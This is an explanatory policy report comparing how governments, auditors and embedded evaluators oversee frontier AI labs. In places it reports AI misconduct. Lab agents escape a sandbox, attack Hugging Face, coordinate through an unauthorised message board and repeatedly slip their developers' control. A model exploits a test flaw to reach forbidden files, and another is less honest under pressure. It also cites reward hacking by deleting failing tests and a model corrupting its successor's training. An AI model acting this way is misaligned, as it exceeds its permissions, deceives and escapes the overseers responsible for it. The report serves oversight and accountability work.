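The federal government's specialists work at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute. CAISI has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS.

The administration briefly considered a stronger measure, which would have tied the release of models to proof of safety. In April 2026 Anthropic released Mythos on a restricted basis. The model could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities in major operating systems by itself. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, then spoke of a possible order under which models would be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe". The June order only created a voluntary framework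 for companies that want to give the government early access.

CSIS also records that on 12 June the government used export controls to block non-US citizens from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. The federal government can therefore cut off most of the world from a model, but it relies on the developer's consent to test that model before release. As a result, officials may have to make major decisions using evidence that the lab selected.

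CAISI can see a finished model before customers do if the lab offers it, but it cannot require the lab to report the training run. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report planned training runs above 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

The administration's main response to the summer's incidents was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI in general.) Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which later White House statements list under SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) sets out the accord's four commitments. The original text had no dates, but the companies and the White House agreed on some on 3 December.

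| Commitment | What it involves | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Roadmap by 31 December 2026, minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hired by 31 December 2026 |
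| Board committee | Receive reports from the teams and auditors, and see that problems get fixed | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The White House statement, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, says only that the companies "will aim" to hold the board meeting. A company could hire an auditor on December 31, fail to hold the board meeting and still claim to have kept its word.

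The Accord's controls apply during training, well before release, which is an advantage over much of the legislation. But the auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, and the published commitments do not give the government a right to read their findings. The labs are promising to govern themselves better, and the Accord gives the government no legal access to verify what they do. Microsoft and Amazon have not signed it.

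Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. At an event the same day, the vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). A Senate bill that would have made government reviews mandatory failed to advance that day. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while the Trump adviser David Sacks treated it as an accomplishment in itself (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

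Stronger federal powers could still follow. According to the Accord, it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. Trump has also talked about a ten-person board to police AI safety (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). A White House task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle rapid AI development. It has commissioned a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability" (Gold, *White House's AI task force gets to work*, 2026).

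### California, New York and Illinois

State laws in California, New York and Illinois go further than federal law, though they mostly require labs to send documents to the state. All three states' laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and place the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. California's Office of Emergency Services and Illinois's emergency management agency receive the reports in those states, and New York is assigning the task to an office in its Department of Financial Services. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) compares the three states' laws in detail.

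These laws define a frontier developer to include anyone who has started training a model and intends to use more than 10^26 FLOP, so a lab is covered before training ends. In Illinois, a large developer must also file a disclosure statement before developing a frontier model. The state then knows which large companies are developing these models, but KPMG's comparison shows no duty to announce a particular training run. Labs' filings cover safety frameworks, serious incidents, risk assessments and newly released models. These provisions do not let California or New York send in their own evaluators.

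From January 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, which is somewhat closer to an inspection. According to CSIS, drafts of the New York and California laws included similar requirements for outside evaluators, but these were dropped, in New York after fierce opposition. The final laws only require developers to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. CSIS describes Europe as divided on the same question, and notes that the EU's AI Act does not require third-party evaluations, although the Commission can order one.

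The state penalties are modest. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, while New York and Illinois can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue, and a far smaller share for the largest labs. The EU's maximum is 3%. A case brought by a state attorney general might hurt a company's reputation more than its finances.

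KPMG describes the state laws as covering models that developers build, deploy or operate even partly in the state, and no leading American lab can easily avoid California. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier companies to follow the strictest common standard everywhere, which would give three states some national influence. That influence may be short-lived. A bipartisan draft federal law, the Great American AI Act, would override state laws on model development for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Nobody has formally introduced it yet.

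*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) defends California's approach as a way to gather evidence before making stricter rules. The labs have most of the expertise, so the law lets them design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, which public bodies then check. The report says California must strengthen its capacity for evaluation. As of late 2026, the state has developed its system for lab-designed practices and disclosure much further than its ability to check what labs disclose.

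California also sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. A lawsuit is a slow way to check a lab, but a US court can order a company to hand over internal documents and make its staff testify under oath, which no state AI agency can do under the new laws. However, the state has to wait for something to go wrong before it can sue, and a judge limits its questions to that event.

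Some of the legislators behind the state laws think AI is likely to advance faster than governments can act. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), five members of the California, New York and Illinois legislatures call on the labs to agree on a common pace of development. The labs would negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that third parties could independently verify. The states have not adopted the idea, and the five lawmakers signed as individuals. They insist that the framework should not replace legislation.

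The statement came out on 3 September, after new reports on how OpenAI's agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board. California State Senate's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* adds that OpenAI was unveiling GPT-6 Astra at the time, its first model to reach the company's own "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. The statement doesn't specify who the third parties would be, what they would measure or what would happen to a lab that broke the agreement, so verifiers don't yet have a claim to check.

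### Britain and China

The strengths of Britain's AI Security Institute are nearly the opposite of the European Commission's. The government created it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, states that it is not a regulator. It began with no statutory right to enter a lab or demand a model, and it has gained access to unreleased models through agreements with the developers.

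The UK AI Security Institute has used its access to labs' models well because it could recruit experts. Its chief scientist came from Google DeepMind and its chief technology officer from OpenAI, and it had a sizeable technical staff while most governments were still looking for their first experts. But a lab that dislikes its findings can, in principle, stop cooperating. Like CAISI, it can examine a finished model before release if the lab agrees, but it has no legal means to discover a training run the lab has not disclosed.

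China has compulsory rules, but they apply mainly to services for the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in 2023. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. During an inspection, the provider must explain the source, scale and type of its training data, how it labelled the data and how the algorithm works. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential.

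On paper, this gives Chinese regulators a broader right to ask about training than any American agency has. But the security assessments focus on what a chatbot might tell the public, including politically forbidden content, and much less on whether a model could escape its developers' control. The 2023 measures also expressly exempt companies and research institutes that develop models without offering them to the public in mainland China, so a Chinese lab could train a frontier model and use it internally without filing anything under the measures.

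The Chinese state can put pressure on domestic companies in ways that no filing rule mentions, so it may well know more than the rules require labs to report. Foreign governments cannot rely on this. The Cyberspace Administration is no more independent of its government than CAISI is, so its assurance that a Chinese lab had kept to a limit would carry little weight with a rival government.

### How the bodies compare

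| Body | Legal access | Skill | Independence | Secrecy | Reach | What it can learn before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Documents, code, weights and employee-level access | Few staff and few qualified experts | Checks on experts' ties to labs | Legal duties for staff and experts | Labs that sell in the EU | Training runs above 10^25 FLOP, if the model is for the EU market |
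| CAISI | None without the lab's agreement | Specialist testers | Part of a government that wants US labs to win | Federal secrecy law | Labs with agreements | Finished models that labs submit |
| Auditors under the Accord | None beyond what the company allows | Depends on the auditor | Hired by the company | Set by contract | Six signatories | Conduct during training, reported to the board |
| California, New York, Illinois | Reports, plus private audits in Illinois from 2028 | Needs strengthening | Public agencies | Exemptions from public-records laws | Models built or used in the state | Who is developing, but not each run |
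| UK AI Security Institute | Began with none, works by agreement | Strong | Part of a ministry | Civil service rules | Labs that agree | Finished models that labs submit |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Inspection and compulsory filing | Hard to judge from outside | Part of the state | Legal duty for officials | Public services in mainland China | Services awaiting launch, but not internal models |

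Only the Commission has both a legal right to be notified of training runs and a right to examine the resulting model, and the research exemption may mean that one right applies without the other. None of these bodies has a general right to inspect a data centre in another country. That would require an international agreement.

### Government inspectors or private auditors

The best argument for government inspectors is that they can compel answers. A private auditor works under a contract, and if the lab refuses to show something, the auditor can complain, qualify the report or resign. The AI Office's experience with voluntary documents suggests that the power to compel answers matters even with labs that want to appear helpful. A government can also use intelligence that no auditor has, and another state is more likely to hold a government than an audit firm responsible for a false assurance.

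If a lab chooses and pays a private auditor, as under the Accord, the auditor has a reason to keep the lab happy, whereas a government inspector's salary does not depend on the lab.

But governments can be influenced too. They may want their labs to win a race with a rival country, and the people who run the labs can be important political donors. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman together gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. Greg Brockman signed the Accord for OpenAI. This does not show that the donation affected the policy, but an inspectorate that answered to the White House would have trouble convincing outsiders that it was neutral.

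The shortage of skilled people also brings regulators and labs close together. One person who worked on *Trust but Verify* has since joined the California office that receives the labs' reports, another has joined Anthropic, and a third has joined OpenAI. These moves are not improper, but they mean that the people who write the rules, the people who enforce them and the people they apply to come from the same small group. A strict ban on recent ties to a lab would reduce the risk of regulatory capture but make the shortage worse.

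Leaks are a risk with either kind of inspector, and guarding against them can mean the state sees less. In Illinois, according to KPMG, the lab keeps the complete audit report and sends the state agency a redacted copy. The agency holds fewer secrets that way, but it has to trust the lab's redactions. The EU gathers more and so has more to protect. Once the Commission has sent a company its preliminary findings, named outside lawyers and experts acting for that company can normally read the Commission's evidence without redactions, including documents from other firms. These readers must sign confidentiality terms, and the Commission can withhold particularly sensitive documents. The rules are fair to the accused company, but a lab will consider who else may read its information when deciding how much to volunteer.

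Governments look weakest on speed. OpenAI disclosed its breach in July, the Commission sent its requests in October, and formal proceedings might begin in December or January. After any preliminary findings, the company must have at least another 21 days to respond. In the five months between the breach and the Bloomberg report, OpenAI had time to release a more capable model. Part of the delay arose because the Commission's powers began only in August, but much of it comes from safeguards that any fair legal process needs.

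The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues for starting with compulsory transparency because AI changes so quickly that detailed rules soon go out of date. This is a good argument against writing technical tests into a statute, but it is less persuasive against giving inspectors a broad right of access, which does not go out of date when the models change. The EU's interim measures also show that a government can act quickly in an emergency if it already has enough evidence.

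Several proposals would combine private expertise with government authority. The draft Great American AI Act would require an assessment by an independent third party, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center. In August 2026, California's legislature sent Governor Gavin Newsom a bill that would create a role for independent organisations that check safety claims, Telecompaper reports in *Californian law-makers back voluntary AI safety framework with third-party checks*. Labs could choose whether to take part.

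The EU's version of this mixture has the fewest gaps. The Commission can appoint outside experts instead of employing everyone with the necessary skill, and it can fine a lab that refuses to admit the experts. They work on the Commission's behalf, so a lab cannot simply replace them if it dislikes their conclusions. The arrangement still needs enough qualified experts who have not recently worked for a lab. As of December 2026, the Commission had publicly confirmed only requests for information in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases.

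## What labs report about themselves

Much of what regulators and the public know about frontier models comes from documents the labs write about their own work. The labs publish some of these and send others to governments in confidence.

### The main documents and filings

A system card is a report that a lab publishes when it releases a model, describing the tests it ran, the results and the safeguards. Brookings explains that California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to publish a transparency report before releasing a frontier model. The report must cover the model's capabilities, intended uses, restrictions and the results of any catastrophic-risk assessments. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a system card that contains this information meets the requirement.

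A safety framework sets out how a lab will measure dangerous abilities and what it will do if a model has them. SB 53 requires large developers to publish one and review it every year. Anthropic has two frameworks, a voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy and a Frontier Compliance Framework written for California and EU law.

A risk report covers all of a lab's models together. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, and the August 2026 edition ran to 186 pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2* (2026). It disclosed Model 2, which was more capable than anything Anthropic had released at the time. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff were using the model "heavily" for coding and other work, and that the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic said it routinely trains exploratory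 versions that it doesn't intend to ship. Because labs publish system cards at release, a model like this might never get one.

Other reports go only to governments. When a lab notifies the European Commission that a model has reached 10^25 FLOP, it can include arguments that the model nevertheless poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also request the model's technical documentation, which must give the training compute and training time. The Commission may therefore have figures that are missing from the public system card.

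In California, large developers send the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These filings are confidential, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Developers also have 15 days to report an incident. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires the report to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. The agency's first annual report to the legislature on these incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

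California's AI law requires developers to report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running when its models attacked Hugging Face, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. An analysis by the California State Assembly puts the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway and has since asked California to toughen the law, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports.

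### A system card read closely

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while only vetted people and organisations get direct access to Mythos. The table covers the main statements in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

| What Anthropic reports | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|
| The training data mixed public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models | No, there are no amounts or names of datasets to check |
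| The web crawler follows website owners' instructions and avoids password-protected pages | Partly, since owners can search their own server logs |
| The model's knowledge ends in June 2026 | Roughly, by asking it about recent events |
| Scores on public benchmarks | Often, by repeating the tests on Fable, though its safeguards may change some scores |
| Experts' ratings of its help with biological and chemical weapons | No, they mostly used an earlier version without safeguards |
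| AI has not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of Anthropic's AI progress | No, the evidence is internal |
| Certain kinds of rule-breaking occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions | No, Anthropic holds the logs |
| Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself | No, but it has little reason to invent this |
| Training compute, number of parameters, and when training and internal use began | Absent from the section on training |

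The knowledge cutoff helps date the training. Some of the training must have used material from June, so that part took place within about three months of release. The cutoff does not show when training began, which could have been much earlier.

The 0.01% figure depends on a total. It would allow up to 100 cases in a million completions, or 100,000 in a billion.

In the biology results, the lab's choice of test changed which model looked more dangerous. Anthropic had recently updated the software for its version of a virology exam on which human experts average 0.221. On the new version, the older model, Mythos 5, scored 0.59 and Opus 5 scored 0.55. On the previous version, Opus 5 led by 0.59 to 0.56. Anthropic does not consider the differences meaningful, which is reasonable when both models are far above the experts. Readers can see the reversal only because Anthropic published both sets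 of scores.

Anthropic also had to decide whether Mythos 5.1 could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new biological or chemical weapon. It concluded that the model could not, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch. The same document contains evidence that a sceptic could cite for the opposite view. In one exercise, five biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, planned a defence against an invented crop disease. The graders could not reliably tell the plant specialists' plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one plant-specialist team on every measure. Five teams are too few to settle the question. The document gives readers enough detail to dispute Anthropic's conclusion, but not enough to repeat the exercise.

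Anthropic's document on Mythos 5.1 includes some unflattering findings. An outside tester caught the model exploiting a flaw in its test environment to read files it should not have been able to reach. Anthropic also found the model less honest under pressure than its other recent models. These findings make the document more credible, but a verifier cannot use them to work out how large the training run was.

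This is a common omission. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* lists the number of parameters, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed for the previous version of Fable. Labs regard such details as trade secrets. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that xAI sued in December 2025 to block a different California law, which requires developers to disclose information about their training data. xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime".

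### Scores for disclosure

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave 13 companies a score out of 100 for what they disclose about their main model. Seven companies submitted reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

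The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40. Some of this probably comes from changes to the questions and the list of companies, so the same companies did not necessarily become a third more secretive. Companies were most opaque about their training data and compute. This is the most important result for verification, because a compute threshold cannot be checked without knowing how much compute was used. Stanford HAI attributes the differences between companies mainly to how much each chooses to prioritise transparency, since the industry as a whole has no strong incentive to disclose.

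The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Ten of the indicators cover information sharing. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, so the grades reflect its view of good practice.

| Company | Information sharing | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | B- | C |
| Google DeepMind | B- | C |
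| Meta | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D | D- |
| xAI | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D- | F |
| Mistral | D- | F |

Every company's grade for information sharing was at least as high as its overall grade. In the institute's judgement, the leading labs are better at describing their safety work than at doing it. Neither index can establish whether a disclosure is true. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the grades do not certify how safely any model performs.

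According to KQED, the institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned commitments to pause development if their models approached certain red lines. This makes development riskier and verification harder. SB 53 holds a lab to its published framework, so inspectors have one less claim to check when a lab deletes a commitment.

### Late, missing and corrected reports

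In spring 2025, Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, its version of a system card, about three weeks after the model became available. It had described the first release as experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. California's SB 53 now limits labs' ability to justify a late report by calling a release experimental, but they can still argue about which models count as frontier models.

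Labs can also plan to report on a model after releasing it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it scheduled the report on whether the model might sabotage its work for shortly after the launch, which meant customers could use the model before outsiders could read the report.

Most corrections are small. After publishing the system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic admitted in a changelog that the card had described a change to one benchmark's grading that the reported runs did not yet include.

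Anthropic made a much more serious admission in its August 2026 risk report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons did not cover contractors' conversations for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. Outsiders would have had great difficulty discovering this because the conversations took place on Anthropic's own systems.

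In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) admits having doubted that the reports would be worthwhile, but was persuaded by the August edition because it contained alarming facts that Anthropic did not have to disclose. Mowshowitz considers it moderately good news overall, provided that Anthropic is not "silently omitting the worst of it", which readers cannot determine from the report alone.

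Congressman Greg Casar faced the same difficulty with the hacking incidents of summer 2026. Anthropic said it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. In a follow-up letter, Casar's office asked what period, models and types of evaluation the review covered, and whether the company could now confirm that there were no others.

### Why governments rely on these reports anyway

Labs have most of the expertise, and they can report on themselves without waiting for a government to hire inspectors. Anthropic's August report, for example, came out only a month after the period it covered.

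In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei defends starting with transparency because rules written in 2023 or 2024, before the risks were clear, might have missed the real dangers. He now wants compulsory testing by qualified third parties. Anthropic would be subject to such a law, though its smaller competitors might find the costs harder to bear.

A false report also carries some legal risk. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the lab's own framework. But it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and its penalties are modest. California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies instead on older laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances.

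The biggest weakness of self-reporting is that the lab chooses the tests, the wording and often the timing. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers or its own suspicions. SB 53 does not require annual third-party audits or incident reports within 72 hours. According to the law firm ZwillGen, both requirements were in SB 1047, an earlier bill that California's governor vetoed.

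Even an honest lab cannot report problems it hasn't noticed. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack on its servers days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of escaped agents for weeks while assuring the public that it kept such tests under strict control.

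The complaint also states that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI allegedly refused to give details of all the incidents and answered subpoenas largely with public material and redacted messages. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. If they are true, a lab can voluntarily disclose one dramatic incident and still leave the public with a poor idea of how often such incidents happen.

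### How outsiders catch a false report

The easiest method is to compare a lab's documents with each other. In February 2026, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without following its own safety framework. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed this, saying the relevant passage in the model's safety report was meant to clarify ambiguous wording in the framework. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

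The watchdog could make its complaint without access to OpenAI's systems because the law required OpenAI to publish its framework. But a lab can more easily explain away a contradiction if its framework is vague, and a lab that publishes little has fewer documents that can contradict each other.

Regulators can make a better comparison because they can check the public system card against confidential filings. If a lab gave the Commission one training time and its investors another, for example, the Commission could ask for the underlying logs.

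Independent estimates of training compute, such as those in Epoch AI's public database, help when a lab publishes no figure. When outsiders don't know the number of parameters or the amount of training data, they can estimate compute from the number of chips, their speed and the running time.

Suppose permits and satellite images suggest that a lab has a 150-megawatt data centre. An H100 chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers and cooling, so the site could run roughly 100,000 of them. Outsiders may know only that training lasted 60 to 120 days, used at least half the chips, and sustained 3 to 4.5 × 10^14 FLOP per second on each.

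The lowest estimate is 50,000 × (60 × 86,400) × (3 × 10^14) ≈ 8 × 10^25 FLOP. The highest is 100,000 × (120 × 86,400) × (4.5 × 10^14) ≈ 4.7 × 10^26 FLOP, about six times as much.

These estimates can expose a large lie. If the lab claimed to have used 10^25 FLOP, even the lowest estimate would be eight times as high. But the estimates are poor for enforcing a threshold. California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP lies inside the range, so outsiders could not tell whether the run had crossed it. The estimates also fail if the lab rented chips at a site that nobody had linked to it.

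### Whistleblowers

An employee can reveal things that comparing documents would not, such as a training run missing from every filing. California's legislature called whistleblower protections "key instruments to increase transparency" in SB 53 (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. These employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. If an employee shows that reporting probably contributed to a punishment, the company must prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same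 action without the report.

These special protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who runs the training cluster may know how much compute a model took and still fall outside the definition. California's general whistleblower law would protect that engineer for reporting a legal violation to the government, but a frightening project can be legal. Neither law gives much protection to someone who goes straight to a newspaper.

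The EU's protection is broader. Since August 2026 its whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, and it protects contractors and former staff as well as employees. They can go to the press under certain conditions, such as when the authorities fail to act. The AI Office also runs an anonymous reporting channel. It is less clear how much the directive would help someone at an American lab in San Francisco.

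There seems to be no public case yet of an employee using the SB 53 protections. The attorney general must publish anonymised figures on whistleblower reports every year from January 2027. Some staff already speak openly, and California's complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees who warn of "irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Their warning is about where the technology is heading, but a verifier would need something more specific, such as the date and size of an unreported training run.

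## External audit and how it compares with self-reporting

In an external audit, people who do not work for the lab examine its models, records or practices. They can look for an unreported training run without waiting for an employee to come forward. Labs have let outsiders test some of their models for years, and in autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let evaluators work inside their companies for weeks or months at a time.

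### What each level of access can settle

| Access | What the auditor gets | Claims it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public product | The same as any customer | Benchmark scores, and whether known tricks defeat the safeguards | Anything the lab runs privately |
| Unreleased model | Early versions, sometimes without safeguards | That the model has a dangerous ability | Whether the lab uses the same version, and whether harder probing would find more |
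| Model internals | Weights, activity inside the network, and the model's raw reasoning | Whether the model wrote about cheating or about being tested | Intentions it did not write down |
| Training records | Logs, data, intermediate versions and chip-hours | The size and dates of a known run, and what behaviour it rewarded | Runs missing from the records |
| Desk and badge | Internal tools, documents and staff | Whether staff followed the safety framework or a promised waiting period | Projects and sites that nobody mentions |

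OpenAI has supported outside testing of unreleased models since the launch of GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside groups examined how well the model could work alone for long periods, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory work and carry out cyberattacks. Such tests can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, because a better prompt or an extra tool might produce a different result.

For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, each participating lab gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw reasoning, and explained how it used and monitored AI internally. Raw reasoning, or chain of thought, is the text a model generates before it answers. It often shows why the model did something, which the final answer may not.

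An auditor with training records can check a run's reported compute against the chip-hours it used. The records also show what the lab rewarded. For example, a coding model may learn to cheat if it earns the same reward for deleting a failing test as for fixing the bug. An auditor who sees only the finished model would have to guess how it learned to do this.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why an auditor might also need to work inside the lab. Apollo, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, argues that some of the worst risks arise while a lab is using a model internally, long before release. For instance, a misaligned model might try to corrupt the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the lab's monitoring covers everything its staff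 run, and an auditor can learn little about those from the model alone. Apollo sells evaluations and so benefits if its argument succeeds, but the argument fits the summer's incidents, which happened during testing.

### From bank supervisors to embedded evaluators

In the September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed that every frontier lab give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the lab kept its safety commitments, report incidents and assess how it trained its models. As a precedent, Amodei cited banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

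The essay argued for acting now because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. Embedded evaluators were the part of the plan a single company could start by itself. Amodei also wanted labs in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and he wanted their governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian states.

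Anthropic immediately committed to embedded evaluators. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised on 12 September to do the same.

The comparison with banks falls short because a bank supervisor works for the state and the bank cannot cancel the arrangement. Amodei's November sequel describes legislation that would partly fix this. It would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators, and would limit both AI's role in improving itself and how fast frontier AI advances overall. A lab could then no longer dismiss its evaluators over embarrassing findings. The essay calls this an early outline, and the details matter, especially who appoints the evaluators and who receives their reports.

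### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic started first. Six METR staff received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

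Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the evidence about risk, including information about compute and training, could help malicious actors or competitors, so the company lets evaluators see it and asks them to publish their conclusions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Evaluators other than METR get less access and more limited rights to publish.

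In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, each with an agreed scope. All four can publish, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

| Evaluator | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and development | Employee-like, for six staff | Risk assessments, with no veto but some redactions |
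| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert human control | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, for six staff over four months | Two reports, with redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Intermediate versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Findings, with redactions and possible delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models and selected tests, for six weeks | One report, with nothing on internal-only models |
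| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Model internals | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the nonprofit research lab Transluce, says that the lab's access is not "employee-like". OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will see at least one internal-only model, the kind that is hardest to check from outside, but cannot publish results about it. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version of the results.

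Some of the terms protect the evaluators. Transluce can publish what it asked to see, what OpenAI refused and how the refusal affected its conclusions. Apollo can do much the same, and under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI cannot demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo cannot publish something it learned from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

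These rights matter because a reader who knows that OpenAI withheld particular records can give the conclusions less weight, whereas a reader of an ordinary system card usually doesn't know what is missing. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain the evaluation's limits as an essential part of the agreement.

Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that OpenAI has fallen short of Altman's promise. OpenAI presents the pilots as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, which asks only for an auditor by 31 December. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027, so the pilots may be a step towards what Altman promised.

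### How fast was Anthropic improving its models?

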